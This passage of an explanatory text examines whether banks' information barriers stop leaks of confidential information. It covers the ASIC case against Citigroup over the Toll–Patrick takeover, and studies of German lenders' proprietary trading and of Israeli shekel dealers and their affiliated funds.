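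The claim failed at the outset for a reason unrelated to the barrier. The law attributes an employee's knowledge to the company only if the employee is an "officer", roughly someone involved in its management, and Manchee was not. Jacobson still decided what Manchee had thought. ASIC alleged he had supposed that Citigroup was acting for Toll on the takeover, but its lawyers never put this to him in those words. The judge read Manchee's answers as admitting only that the thought could have occurred to him, not that it had.

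He also accepted Manchee's explanation that he sold because he thought Darwell, his risk manager, was worried about risk. Darwell had asked about his aggressive buying. Besides, a trader who had guessed the secret might have been expected to keep his shares or buy more. Truth on the Market's *A Bizarre Insider Trading Case from Down Under* (2006) had raised a similar objection when ASIC sued, arguing that the case would have made sense if a banker had told the trader about the bid and the trader had then bought.

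The sale is weaker evidence than it seems that the trader had not guessed his bank was advising Toll. If he had guessed, he might have sold to avoid holding the shares when the news came out. The money he gave up by selling suggests that he was not trying to profit from a secret, but he could have known one and been cautious. His testimony is too hedged to settle the question.

Darwell's evidence is clearer. He was on the public side too, and by his own account Sinclair's remark made him suspect that Citigroup was involved "in some capacity". The judge held that this fell short of the supposition ASIC had alleged, and that Darwell had kept his suspicion to himself. That answers the legal claim, but part of the secret had probably crossed the barrier. It went no further because Darwell chose not to ask and was careful in what he said.

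Even if Manchee guessed correctly, his guess might not have counted as inside information. By 3:37 pm the share price already reflected a good chance of a bid, and the judge thought that news of Citigroup's role would not have moved it materially.

### Whether the barrier was adequate

ASIC's second insider-trading claim did not depend on Manchee's thoughts. Senior officers of Citigroup knew all day that Toll would probably bid on Monday, so the bank itself had inside information while it traded. Its defence was the information barrier. Under Australian law a company had to satisfy three conditions:

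- Someone other than the employees who held the information decided on the trade.
- The company had arrangements that could reasonably be expected to keep the information, and any advice about the trade from people who held it, away from whoever made that decision.
- Neither the information nor any such advice in fact reached that person.

Jacobson compared the arrangements with five elements listed in an English case, all of which Citigroup had: physical separation, regular training, procedures and records for wall-crossings, monitoring by compliance staff, and disciplinary sanctions. But ASIC did not cross-examine Monaci on whether the arrangements were adequate, and called no evidence about industry standards. The finding of adequacy therefore mainly concerns the design of Citigroup's barrier, which ASIC had barely contested.

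ASIC argued that the improvised events of the afternoon proved the barrier inadequate. The judge agreed that Sinclair had not followed the procedures and that Manchee had stayed uninformed only because Darwell was discreet. But he held that a single lapse did not make the barrier inadequate, because the law did not demand "absolute perfection" and no set of written procedures could cover every conceivable risk.

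This ruling is narrower than it sounds, because the judge found that the lapse had not given Manchee the inside information. If it had, the third condition would have failed, and Citigroup would have lost its defence however good its procedures were. It also mattered who gave the order. The judge accepted that "Don't buy any more" might count as advice about the trade, but Darwell, who said it, did not have the inside information. Had Sinclair, who did, given Manchee the same order, the defence would have been much harder to sustain.

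ASIC suggested that Citigroup should have brought its proprietary traders over the wall before the announcement. Jacobson rejected this because a wall-crossing could itself signal that a deal was coming. ASIC also proposed requiring Toll's informed consent to the bank's trading. He rejected that too, because Parliament had made barriers a defence, and under this proposal they would never be one without the client's consent.

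The judge was less impressed by the compliance evidence than the result suggests. Solicitors had drafted Monaci's 83-page statement, and the judge said it would have been more convincing if Monaci had helped prepare it. He wrote that adequate arrangements require "more than a raft of written policies and procedures", and that employees must understand them and be able to apply them. *Chinese wall holds up at investment bank* (2007), a lawyer's commentary published within weeks, highlighted these remarks, and Euromoney's *A big win for the banks* drew the same lesson for practitioners.

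### The conflict that remained

ASIC's main complaint was that Citigroup should not have been trading Patrick shares for itself at all while advising Toll. It sued under conflict-of-interest rules that, according to The Irish Times' *Insider trading case to test Chinese walls*, Australia had introduced after a series of financial scandals. The claim depended on Citigroup owing Toll a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put its client's interests first. The judge found that Citigroup's dealings with Toll had all the marks of a fiduciary relationship, but he enforced the engagement letter, which expressly excluded one. He discussed Tuch's earlier argument that banks advising on takeovers should owe this duty, and left the policy question to Parliament.

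Tuch returned to the case in *Financial conglomerates and information barriers*, arguing that, as with Verizon, the bank's purchases harmed its client to the extent that they raised the price the client paid. This objection holds even if the barrier worked perfectly. Manchee bought more than half of his shares in a burst that began at about 2:55 pm, when, according to the stock exchange, the day's steep price rise began. But his purchases were only about 6 percent of the Patrick shares traded that day, and the rumours were spreading at the same time. Toll's finance chief told the court that he would have preferred Citigroup not to trade, but that knowing about the trading would not have changed any of Toll's decisions.

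The trial also supports Tuch's point that leaks are hard to prove, because even with the emails, trading records and witnesses, the judge had to decide what one man had been thinking on a pavement.

Other critics blamed the legislation. *All in all, just another brick in the wall* argues that too few cases exist to make the barrier defence clear, and recommends a better statute. Young (2007) writes in *Citi let off the hook* that ASIC's chairman said he was not disappointed, because the case had clarified the law. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Conflicts of serious interest to ASIC* reports that a later ASIC review of research and corporate advisory work across the industry found "inconsistent" practices and "inadequate" barriers. These findings suggest that the ruling had not settled matters in practice, though they are not evidence about Citigroup in 2005.

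### Decisions that other people can see

The order to Manchee was only one way Citigroup's handling of the secret might have become visible to outsiders. Its high-profile transport analyst, Jason Smith, published nothing on 19 August, even though Patrick had cut its profit forecast the day before. The stock exchange told ASIC that his silence might have prompted some of the buying, and one of the exchange's surveillance analysts called it a "clue" to the price rise. The judge thought it was a clue only with hindsight. He may have been right that few investors noticed it, but a few would have been enough to start the buying.

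In a 1987 case about a law firm, an Australian judge had warned that people who work together can communicate without words, "by attitudes, facial expression or even by avoiding people one is accustomed to see". Jacobson quoted the warning and thought it apt. Official decisions can also give information away. People above the wall can keep the reasons for a decision secret, but they usually need someone on the other side to carry it out, and that person can see what has changed.

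Citigroup tried to avoid this by keeping Patrick off its restricted list until Toll had announced the bid, because adding it earlier would have been a signal. That left Manchee free to buy more than a million shares. When Sinclair found out, he could either let the buying continue and attract suspicion, or have someone stop it and risk Manchee guessing why.

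## German banks trading in their borrowers' shares

Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2023), in *Know Your Customer*, asked whether German banks trade more successfully in the shares of companies that borrow from them. This way of looking for leaks does not depend on what any trader was thinking, whereas the Citigroup trial partly did. The results below come from the paper's July 2026 revision.

German law requires a bank to obtain financial information before it lends, and loan contracts commonly require the borrower to report material changes in its business afterwards. A company planning a takeover often tells its bank early because it needs financing. The information barrier should keep this information from the bank's proprietary traders.

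Germany is a good place to study this question because its companies traditionally keep close ties with a main lender, the Hausbank, and its banks may still trade on their own account. An EU expert group proposed banning such trading in 2012, but the member states could not agree, and the EU relied on information barriers instead. Germany then passed its own Bank Separation Act, which gave banks with very large trading businesses until July 2016 to move proprietary trading into a separate subsidiary. The Act exempts trading connected with hedging and seems to have changed little. The banks in the study traded more in 2017 than in 2012 or 2013, and its results were similar before and after the reform.

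### Matching loans with trades

The study linked records from two agencies. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, keeps a register of all but the smallest corporate loans (the threshold was €1.5 million, and €1 million from 2015). BaFin, the financial regulator, received a report of every securities trade by every bank with a German licence, on or off an exchange. Nobody had linked these records for supervision before. BaFin's trading data showed when a bank bought a company's shares, but not whether the bank was also lending to that company.

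The Bundesbank merged the records for the researchers, who studied 47 banks that traded regularly in the shares of 618 listed German companies outside the financial sector between 2012 and 2017. The data cover about 168 million trades, worth €3.5 trillion, and 39,994 corporate events such as earnings reports, forecasts, dividends and takeovers.

The researchers treated a bank as a company's main lender if, in the quarter before an event, it was the largest lender or supplied at least 25 percent of the company's loans. Of the 47 banks, 28 were the main lender to at least one company. The five largest banks accounted for 83 percent of these relationships, so the findings describe a few big banks more than the whole industry. The findings hold when any one bank is left out.

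For each bank and event, the researchers counted the shares the bank bought in the two weeks beforehand, subtracted those it sold, and divided the result by the company's total number of shares. They called the event good news if the share price rose relative to the German market in the three days around it, and bad news if it fell. They then estimated this equation:

net purchases = β₁ × lender + β₂ × (lender × good news) + event effect + bank-and-industry effect + error

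"Lender" equals 1 if the bank is the company's main lender and 0 if it isn't. "Good news" equals 1 if the news is good and 0 if it is bad. β₁ is the extra amount a main lender bought before bad news, so a negative value means it sold. β₂ is how much more it bought before good news than before bad news.

The other two terms rule out simpler explanations. The event effect compares banks trading the same shares before the same news, which removes the influence of anything all banks could foresee. The bank-and-industry effect compares a bank's trades in a borrower's shares with its trades in the shares of similar companies that it does not lend to. Tuch had proposed both comparisons as benchmarks for detecting leaks.

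### Better than a coin flip

The researchers also used a simpler measure. They called a bank's trading "suspicious" if it bought before good news and sold afterwards, or sold before bad news and bought afterwards. A bank that flipped a coin for each trade would get each one right half the time, so it would show this pattern in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent of cases. Across all events the banks showed it in 25.7 percent, so their professional traders were barely better than chance at predicting how a company's news would move its shares.

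The 25 percent figure assumes that the second trade doesn't depend on the first. But a desk that has bought shares will often sell them later whatever happens, so a safer benchmark is what other banks did before the same kind of news. Before unscheduled news that moved the price by more than 2 percent, banks that were not the main lender showed the pattern in 25.8 percent of cases. Main lenders showed it 6.2 percentage points more often, or in about 32 percent of cases. They also got the first trade right 9.2 percentage points more often than other banks, which did so in 49.7 percent of cases.

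A difference of six points is large relative to the other banks' performance, but it is weak evidence about any particular trade. Of every 32 suspicious cases among main lenders, about 26 would have occurred anyway, so a regulator who investigated them all would find that most were luck.

Main lenders had their largest edge before unscheduled news, such as profit warnings, standalone forecasts and dividend cuts. If they merely had better analysts, they should have done best before earnings reports, which traders can prepare for because companies publish the dates well in advance. β₂, measured in basis points (ten-thousandths of the company's shares), was 0.03 across all events, 0.20 for unscheduled earnings-related news and 0.31 for the part of that news that moved the price by more than 2 percent. There was no reliable effect where unscheduled news moved the price by less than 2 percent.

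Main lenders built up these positions mostly in the last two weeks before the news and unwound them within about a month afterwards. Trading around takeovers and other deals followed the same pattern, and the effect was larger when the borrower was the target or the seller.

The amounts were small. For the sample's average company, worth €2.2 billion, 0.31 basis points is about €68,000 of shares. The 0.31 figure is an average that includes the many cases in which the lender did not trade, so the positions banks did take were larger.

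The researchers measured profits by revaluing each bank's holdings every day, as trading desks do, using data that covered 33 of the banks from 2014. A main lender earned about €400,000 more per quarter on a borrower's shares than on the shares of a company it did not lend to. When the researchers compared the same bank and company in quarters with and without the lending relationship, the estimate rose to about €800,000, but it was not statistically significant, so €400,000 is the safer estimate.

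Main lenders had 11 such borrowers on average, so each bank gained roughly €4.4 million a quarter. This is small for a large bank, since losses in the worst quarters of proprietary trading exceeded €580 million. But the banks lost money on average when they traded shares of companies to which they were not the main lender.

Single positions could earn far more. Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2025) gave an example in conference slides also titled *Know Your Customer*. An unnamed bank built a large position in a company's shares six to seven days before the company announced its earnings. The shares then rose about 5 percent more than the market, and the bank reduced its holding and made around €5 million. The bank was the company's main lender and had recently granted it a large loan. The researchers added that the bank might have had expertise in the company.

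### Expertise or a leak

A bank that lends to many carmakers may employ people who understand the industry, and their skill could help its traders without any confidential information crossing the barrier. Comparing a bank's trades within one industry controls for industry-wide skill, but not for a special understanding of one company, which a bank might well have about its largest borrowers.

Such understanding takes time to build and should outlast the loan, whereas a company stops sending its bank private reports soon after the loan ends. So Haselmann and colleagues compared the same bank's trading in the same company's shares at different times. β₂ was 0.27 while the bank was main lender, −0.07 in the periods before and after the relationship combined, and 0.03 in the period after alone. Neither of the last two figures differs reliably from zero.

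The researchers interpret this as an edge that disappears when the loan ends. The evidence that the change is this immediate is a little weaker than it looks, because there are few observations from after a loan. The published statistics imply a 95 percent range of about −0.22 to 0.28 for that period, which just includes the 0.27 found during the loan. The range for all periods outside the lending relationship, about −0.31 to 0.17, excludes 0.27, so the data still show clearly that the edge belongs to the lending period.

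The edge also grew when the bank had just received information. In the quarter after a main lender made a large new loan, β₂ was about three times as large as in other quarters for the same bank and borrower. The result depends on loan size. When the researchers counted every increase of at least a third and more than €2 million as a new loan, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

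The other test of whether the banks trade on expertise rather than leaked information uses events that involve two companies, mostly takeovers and alliances. Suppose a bank lends to company A but not to company B, and A is secretly planning to buy B. The bank's loan officers may know about the plan because A needs financing. If the secret reaches the bank's traders, they can profit by trading B's shares before the announcement, but they should have no advantage before other news about B. A bank that understood B well would have an advantage before both kinds of news.

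Banks were about 20 percentage points more likely to show the suspicious pattern in B's shares before an event that B shared with their borrower. The researchers found no such difference before B's other events, despite having about 75,000 observations. The 20-point estimate is based on only 742 observations of joint events, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 35 points.

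This test rules out expertise in B, but the trades could still reflect expertise in A. Someone who follows A closely might guess which company it will buy next, and that skill would help only at joint events. The timing test is evidence against this explanation, since a bank should still understand A after its loan has ended.

The results of both tests could also arise without a leak if a bank's traders study a company unusually hard while it is a client and lose interest when it leaves. Martin and Chen's results on analysts left the same possibility open. But to explain the German results, this extra study would have to help most with surprise announcements, which are the hardest to predict from public information, and also help traders guess takeover partners. That makes a leak the simpler explanation. Haselmann and colleagues write that their tests "all but rule out" expertise, which is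 fair if expertise means lasting knowledge of a company.

The banks themselves benefited, and the researchers found no significant sign that their clients traded ahead of the same news. At Morgan Stanley, by contrast, favoured clients had received the information. The effect appeared in trades the banks had labelled as proprietary but not in those labelled as market-making, in which a dealer stands ready to buy and sell for others.

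### Signs of concealment

Traders who knowingly trade on secret information have a reason to hide what they are doing. Haselmann and colleagues looked for evidence of hiding in two places, starting with the size of the news, since a big price move is likely to make a regulator look at who traded beforehand. Almost all the insider-trading prosecutions that BaFin described in its annual reports for 2012 to 2017 concerned price moves of more than 10 percent.

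The main lenders' edge appeared when unscheduled news moved the price by 2 to 6 percent (β₂ was 0.34) and by 6 to 10 percent (0.40), but disappeared above 10 percent (0.03). The researchers conclude that banks avoided trades that would have drawn attention. To do so, a trader would have to know roughly how large the price move would be, which a tip may not reveal. The largest moves may also come from shocks that surprised the company as well as the market, in which case the lender had no inside information to leak.

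A main lender's trading was 10 to 13 percentage points more likely to show the suspicious pattern if the bank had built its position through an unusually large number of trades for its size. The result held when the researchers followed the same bank and company over time, so the bank's way of trading a company's shares changed when it became that company's main lender.

Many small trades are harder for a regulator to spot than a few large ones, but they also move the price less. A trader who was confident for a legal reason would also split up an order, to avoid paying more for the later shares. The pattern is therefore stronger evidence that the traders expected the price to move than that they feared being caught.

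The banks' trading partners seem to have suspected that the banks might know more than they did. Trading on an exchange is anonymous, but two parties who deal directly, "over the counter", know each other's identity and can ask for a better price from someone who may know more. The researchers matched each trade by a main lender in a borrower's shares with a trade in the same shares by a bank that was not a main lender, typically 12 seconds earlier. Main lenders paid about one cent more per share when they bought over the counter rather than on an exchange, and received almost one cent less when they sold. This difference was more than a fifth of the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which a share can be bought and sold at a given moment.

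The comparison covers all the main lenders' trades in their borrowers' shares, not only those before news, so it measures a general wariness of main lenders. That wariness does not prove that a secret leaked, but the people who set the prices stood to lose money if they misjudged the risk. Before good news that would move the price substantially, main lenders also favoured exchanges, where nobody could identify them. The researchers found no such preference before bad news.

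### Limits that carry information

A loan officer could tell a trader a secret, but the study also proposes that information could leak through risk management without anyone deliberately breaking a rule. Risk managers check whether the bank could survive its losses. If a company fails, a bank that has lent it money and also owns its shares loses on both, so risk managers work above the wall, where they can see information from both sides.

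Under the December 2012 edition of BaFin's Minimum Requirements for Risk Management (MaRisk), which the Bundesbank publishes in English, the staff who control risk must have "unrestricted access to all information needed to perform their tasks". A bank may not make a trade that exposes it to market prices without a limit on that risk, and traders generally also need a limit for each company whose securities they hold. The bank must keep the person responsible for a position informed of the limits that apply and how much of them the position uses. Haselmann and colleagues add that when risk managers set limits for the whole bank, they take account of the credit ratings that the lending side gives its borrowers.

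So one department knows what the lenders know and decides how much the traders may hold. Suppose the trading desk has sold a borrower's shares short, and the lending side learns that another company is about to make a generous offer for the borrower. The risk managers can see that the bank is about to lose money. If they lower the desk's limit, the traders have to buy back some of the shares, perhaps without ever learning why, and the bank avoids part of the loss. Sinclair faced a similar choice at Citigroup, but he had to improvise, while risk managers change limits routinely.

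A lower limit can breach the barrier in two ways. Traders may work out the reason for it, as Manchee might have done from his unexplained order. But the bank also profits if they simply obey, because the secret has then influenced their trading although none of them has learned it.

A limit can force a desk to shrink a position that is about to lose money. The researchers had no data on limits, so they looked at what main lenders did with positions they already held. The table shows how much more main lenders bought than other banks before unscheduled news that moved the price by more than 2 percent. The other banks held the same kind of position 15 days before the news. The figures are in basis points of the company's shares, and a minus sign means extra sales.

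| Position 15 days before the news | Before good news | Before bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Short (gains if the price falls) | +0.81 | +0.17, not significant |
| Long (gains if the price rises) | +0.16 | −0.25 |
| None | +0.04, weakly significant | −0.03, not significant |

The largest effects are where we would expect them if information leaked by the limits route. Main lenders with short positions bought heavily before good news, and those with long positions sold before bad news. Main lenders with no position, and so nothing to cut, traded little. A trader with a direct tip could have opened a new position, although some desks with no position in a company may never have traded its shares.

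Tighter risk limits cannot explain all of this trading. Main lenders that already owned a borrower's shares bought more of them before good news, and this effect is statistically significant. A risk manager who wants to reduce the bank's exposure has no reason to make a desk add to a winning position. A direct tip would explain the purchases.

A direct tip would also explain most of the rest of the table. A trader who hears that good news is coming will first close any short position, and one who hears of bad news will sell shares already held, which is easier than borrowing shares to sell short. The signs of concealment also suggest that the traders knew what they were doing, since a trader who was only obeying a limit would have nothing to hide. The two sides could certainly have talked, and in 2012 SEC examiners found much undocumented talk of this kind at US firms.

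Haselmann and colleagues have become more careful about the limits route. Their 2025 slides stated that risk management "is a source of these flows", but in the 2026 paper they call it a plausible pathway and accept that their findings do not prove it. The slides also included a test that is not in the 2026 paper. In that test, the main lenders' edge was concentrated among borrowers whose risk the bank assessed with the most detailed type of internal model that regulators allow, which is where risk managers have the most information. But large, sophisticated banks are the most likely to use such models, and they may differ from other banks in many ways.

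The banks' own records could help show how information may have reached the traders. Limits would look like a much more likely route if they changed shortly before the well-timed trades, and conversations would look more likely if they did not. The study had neither the limits nor any record of what people said. It infers the flow of information from the trades, and nobody has observed it directly.

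### Two sets of rules

If information travels through limits, a bank can leak it by following the rules. Banking regulators want one department to see lending and trading together, because otherwise a bank can fail without anyone having noticed its total risk. But market regulators don't want anyone who influences a trade to know the lending side's confidential information. Haselmann and colleagues argue that this conflict is inherent in any bank that both lends and trades, and that earlier debates had not recognised it.

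Article 10 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation lets employees pass on inside information in the normal exercise of their duties, so a loan officer may lawfully tell a risk manager about a coming takeover. But the bank loses the protection of Article 9(1) if anyone who may have influenced the trade had the information. A risk manager who knows of the takeover and lowers the limit on the target's shares seems to be such a person. Losing the protection would not by itself prove insider dealing.

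The judge in the Citigroup case could treat "Don't buy any more" as harmless partly because the manager who said it had not been told about the bid. Central risk managers are often told about such deals because of the banking rules.

MaRisk requires banks to separate risk control from trading all the way up to the management board. This stops traders from pressuring the people who check them, but it doesn't stop risk control from influencing traders, since its job is to set their limits. The Bank Separation Act leaves the same gap because it moves proprietary trading into another company but keeps risk management central. This may be one reason the researchers' results did not change after the reform.

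Banks could set trading limits from public information alone, so that a change in a limit would reveal nothing confidential. But the limits would then not reflect what the lenders know about a borrower in trouble, and using that knowledge is much of the reason for having a central department. A bank could also permanently stop its own trading in the shares of every company to which it is the main lender. Unlike a sudden ban, this would not signal that a particular deal was coming.

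The United States went further with the Volcker Rule. James Barth, a finance professor at Auburn University, told ProMarket that the German findings seem to support those who favoured that rule and the proposed European ban. In the same article, Ata Can Bertay of Sabanci Business School in Istanbul spoke of the "ineffectiveness of ethical walls", which goes beyond the evidence. The study measured what got past the barriers but could not measure what they stopped, because it had no banks without barriers for comparison. If every secret had reached the traders, main lenders would probably have been right much more often than six extra times in a hundred.

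The findings may also be specific to their place and time. Close ties between companies and their main lenders make Germany a likely place to find a leak, and some studies of US dealers have found none. The trading data end in 2017, when EU rules replaced the German reporting system, so they don't reflect any improvements banks have since made to their barriers. About three quarters of the period came before July 2016, when the current Market Abuse Regulation replaced the earlier EU directive.

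The risk-management rules have also changed, with a new edition of MaRisk taking effect on 30 June 2026. It relies more on general principles and less on detailed instructions, but BaFin wrote in a cover letter published by the Bundesbank (2026) that this did not generally lower its requirements. Banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly no longer fall under MaRisk, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin's 9th revision of the MaRisk* (2026), though some may continue to follow parts of it voluntarily. These are the most significant banks and should include the big lenders behind most of the relationships in the study. EU banking rules still require them to manage lending and trading risks centrally.

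## Dealers and their own funds: a barrier that held

The German results suggest that secrets passed from lenders to traders inside the same bank up to 2017. Lee, Nathan and Wang (2024), in *China Walls*, looked for a similar leak between banks' currency dealers and the investment funds those banks own, and found no sign of one. The May 2025 version of the study covers 21 million trades in the Israeli shekel between 2019 and 2024, from Bank of Israel records that name both parties to each trade.

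A fund that wants shekels usually buys them from a dealer, a business that quotes a price and trades with its own money and is often part of a large bank. The dealer sees its clients' orders before the rest of the market does. Very large orders can move the exchange rate, so a fund that hears of one early can profit, and if the fund and the dealer have the same owner, the owner gains too. Banking groups therefore put an information barrier between their dealers and their funds. They do not put one between two of their own funds, and the study uses this difference.

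### What funds do when a dealer makes a large trade

Lee and colleagues could not observe what dealers told anyone, so they picked the days on which a dealer probably had most to tell. Traders tend to trade larger amounts when they have valuable information, so the researchers took each exceptionally large trade by a dealer as a sign that the dealer had some. They then measured how much other firms traded that day, adding purchases and sales together because a tip might lead a fund to do either.

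Suppose the dealer of bank A makes such a trade. The study compares the trading of these funds:

- Affiliated funds belong to bank A, and the barrier should keep the dealer's information from them.
- Client funds have other owners but often trade with bank A's dealer.
- Unrelated funds have other owners and never trade with bank A's dealer.

The researchers use the difference-in-differences comparison described earlier, with trading volume in place of returns. They take the rise among affiliated or client funds and subtract the rise among unrelated funds, which reflects events that affected everyone, such as an interest-rate announcement. They exclude any client that traded with the dealer on the day of the large trade or afterwards, so the clients' extra trading cannot simply be the other side of the dealer's own trades.

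The researchers also test whether trading by one fund is linked to trading by others in the same group. When one fund makes an exceptionally large trade, they measure how much the other funds trade, again relative to unrelated funds. The table gives the change in daily trading in standard deviations, a measure of how much a firm's trading normally varies from day to day.

| Funds compared with unrelated funds | Separation from the firm that made the large trade | May 2025 version | December 2024 version |
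|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the dealer | Same owner, barrier | −0.02 | No detectable change |
| Clients of the dealer | Different owner, no barrier | +1.9 | +0.76 |
| Affiliated with the fund that made the trade | Same owner, no barrier | +1.7 | +1.80 |

Suppose one standard deviation of a fund's daily trading is $4 million. On the day of the large trade, a client fund would trade about $7.6 million more than usual, relative to unrelated funds. A fund affiliated with the dealer would trade about $80,000 less, which is practically no change.

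### Why the zero is believable

The result near zero is unlikely to come from a test too crude to detect a leak, because the same test picked up a large response among clients, where other research had led the researchers to expect one. For example, *The Relevance of Broker Networks for Information Diffusion in the Stock Market* (Di Maggio, Franzoni and colleagues, 2017) found that brokers in the US stock market who handled well-informed trades leaked them to their best clients, who then made similar trades through the same broker.

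Funds with no barrier between them traded much more when a sister fund made a large trade. This suggests that firms in one group are interested in each other's information, and that the zero is not simply due to a lack of interest. Both funds might instead have heard about something from a dealer they shared, so the researchers looked separately at funds that used different dealers. The 1.80 in the December version comes from these funds. The figure was 3.15 for funds that shared a dealer.

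This comparison is less convincing than the one with clients. Two funds in one group often do the same work, and the same manager or committee may decide for both. They would then trade on the same day without sharing information. The researchers checked that affiliated funds' trading did not start to rise before the event day, as it sometimes should if both funds were following a common source. But a decision that reached both funds on the same day would pass this check. So the 1.7 probably overstates how much a dealer and a fund would share without the barrier.

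Dealers might tip clients and ignore their own funds even if there were no barrier. A dealer who tips off a client can expect more business from that client, but an affiliated fund cannot return the favour, because dealers hardly ever trade with their affiliated funds. The December version reports that these trades totalled $5.51 over the whole period. The bank as a whole would gain from a tip to its own fund, but the employee who gave it would gain only if the bank rewarded it.

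The lack of trade also gives the dealer and the affiliated fund little reason to talk. At Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the trouble came from people whose work required them to talk to each other. A barrier is much easier to keep when both sides can do their business without contact.

### How large a leak could have gone unseen

In the December version, the data ruled out, with 95 percent confidence, a rise of more than 0.53 standard deviations in the affiliated funds' trading. That limit is about 70 percent of the clients' response in the same version, so a leak half as strong as the one to clients could have gone undetected.

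The researchers also ran the test in the other direction, measuring how much dealers traded when a fund made a large trade. They could rule out a rise of more than 0.082 among affiliated dealers, but dealers who regularly traded with the fund showed a rise of 0.182. The affiliated dealers' response was therefore less than half as large, if they responded at all. The researchers also found no leak when they looked separately at crises and calmer times, hedge funds and other funds, and large and small firms.

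The clients' figure more than doubled between the two versions, which suggests that the size of these effects depends a good deal on how the analysis is done. Nathan (2026) still listed the study as a working paper in July 2026, so the figures may change again. The zero for affiliated funds appears in both versions.

Some leaks would not show up in total trading. If a fund had planned to buy dollars and a tip led it to sell the same amount instead, its volume would not change. *Turning a blind eye* (2020), an anthropological study of New York investment banks, describes people crossing barriers through "non-verbalized and embodied" exchanges that are not illegal in themselves. A hint of this kind may be too vague to make a fund trade noticeably more on a particular day.

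Lee and colleagues argue that a dealer who keeps quiet when information is most valuable will also keep quiet when it is less valuable. The German results give some reason for doubt. Main lenders there had an edge before moderately important news but none before the largest price moves, which regulators are most likely to investigate. A dealer who wanted to help an affiliated fund safely might avoid those days too. But the same dealers were apparently willing to inform clients on those days, so they can't have been very worried about attention in general.

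### Whether enforcement made the difference

Lee and colleagues credit the barrier's success to regulators, mainly American ones. Israel neither requires nor enforces these barriers. It doesn't need to, because Israeli law forbids a holding company to own both a dealer and another kind of investment firm, and no Israeli dealer in the data has an affiliated fund. The groups that do have both are foreign, and all of them are active in the United States, so the SEC can punish them for a weak barrier wherever they trade. This also makes the data more trustworthy. Banks report their trades to the Bank of Israel, which is not the authority that would punish them for a leak, so they have little reason to falsify the reports.

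The researchers date active US enforcement from 2018, citing Barrack and colleagues for the cases that followed, but that date is hard to defend. Congress imposed the duty on brokerage firms in 1988, and Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act places a similar duty on firms that manage funds. In 2012 the SEC penalized Goldman Sachs for a weak barrier without charging any misuse of information. Penalties against Wells Fargo Advisors and Deutsche Bank's US arm followed in 2014 and 2016. Cases may have become more frequent from 2018, but firms already faced the threat of enforcement.

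Whatever the right date, the study cannot test whether enforcement closed a leak. The shekel records begin in January 2019, so the researchers cannot look for a leak in earlier data and then check whether it disappeared. They also cannot compare groups that US regulators can reach with groups that they cannot, because every group in the data is within reach.

The December version used timing to explain why the German study found a leak. The German data run from 2012 to 2017, when the United States was still phasing in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main reform after the 2008 crisis. But German banks trading German shares mainly follow German and EU rules, so it isn't clear why a US reform would have changed their behaviour.

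Currency dealers had another reason to be careful. Avci, Schipani and Seyhun write in *Eliminating Conflicts of Interests in Banks* that large international banks colluded for at least a decade to rig exchange rates, partly by trading ahead of their clients' orders. The scandal became public years before 2018. By mid-2016 the currency market had the first part of a global code of conduct, which *Traders and Compliance Professionals Take Note* (2016) presented to practitioners as a statement of best practice. That briefing also discussed how US derivatives regulators might prosecute a bank employee who revealed the bank's positions to a hedge fund.

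The scandal and the code might explain why dealers became more discreet in general, but not why they were discreet only with their affiliated funds. Both should have discouraged tips to clients at least as much, and clients apparently still received them. The explanation must therefore apply to affiliated funds and not to clients. The barrier could be the explanation, and so could the lack of any business between the dealer and the fund. The data do not distinguish between these, and they cannot show whether a bank keeps its barrier because it fears the SEC or because it wants its clients' trust.

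The study does establish that common ownership doesn't make a barrier useless. Poser suspected in 1988 that at some firms the barrier was a fiction. In this study, any flow of information between two businesses of the same bank was too small to detect, while the dealers' ordinary clients seem to have learned a good deal.

### From currency orders to takeover secrets

A takeover secret is harder to keep than news of a large currency order because it is worth far more and stays valuable for longer. A target's shares can jump by a third in a day, as Rural Cellular's did, while major currencies rarely move by more than a percent or two. Lee and colleagues expect private knowledge about a currency to lose its value within a few trading days, but takeover talks can go on for months, leaving time for a hint to spread and for a trader to buy in small amounts.

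The two kinds of barrier also separate different people. Wall-crossings, senior managers and central risk staff all connect the private side, where takeover secrets start, with the trading desks. A bank has less reason to manage an affiliated fund's risks together with its dealer's, because the fund mostly invests other people's money.

*Strategic Communication among Banks* (Bittner, Fecht and colleagues, 2024) is the closest counterpart for takeovers to the currency study. It covers the proprietary trading of 37 German banks from 2010 to 2016, based on the trade reports that banks send to BaFin. The banks advising on a deal did not buy the target's shares before the bid became public. But banks with close ties to the target's adviser, measured by how often the two had made syndicated loans together, bought in the 30 days before the announcement and made a profit.

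Banks with close ties to the buyer's adviser showed no such pattern. Bittner and colleagues explain the difference by what each adviser wants for its client. Early purchases can raise the takeover price, which helps the target's shareholders and hurts the buyer. In deals where connected banks had bought early, the buyer did pay a higher premium, and the deal was no less likely to succeed. The effect was stronger in cash deals, which had larger expected trading gains.

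The researchers do not know which employees passed the information on. If loan officers did, it would have crossed barriers inside both banks, from advisers to lenders at one and from lenders to traders at the other. The advising bank's own traders stayed out of the market, so a check of their accounts would not have shown that the secret had left the bank.

The shekel dealers' information also seems to have gone to business partners outside the group, not to the group's own funds. In both studies the outsiders could offer something in return, either trading business or a share in future loans. Like the currency result, the takeover result is inferred statistically from trades, and other explanations may remain.

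### Why earlier studies disagree

Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, had already found little sign of leaks in the stock market. Using data that recorded which brokerage firm handled each trade, they tested in several ways whether investment banks' clients traded profitably on secrets the banks held through takeover advice, share offerings or lending. They concluded that institutional investors are "reluctant to use inside information in traceable manners".

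According to Bittner and colleagues, the takeover part of the study looked for clients buying a target's shares through the brokerage arm of the bank that was advising on the deal. A client with a tip could have placed the order with a different broker, and the purchase would then have looked unconnected. The study is therefore good evidence that clients did not commonly trade on secrets through the bank that held them, but weaker evidence that they did not receive the secrets.

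Jegadeesh and Tang (2010) grouped trades by fund instead of by broker and got a different result. Funds whose main broker was also advising the target were net buyers of the target's shares before the announcement, and their purchases were significantly profitable, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Institutional Trading around M&A Announcements* (2019). Grouping by fund can catch purchases that a fund made through other brokers. The finding also fits the idea that information goes to those who pay for it, since a fund's main broker usually earns the most from its business.

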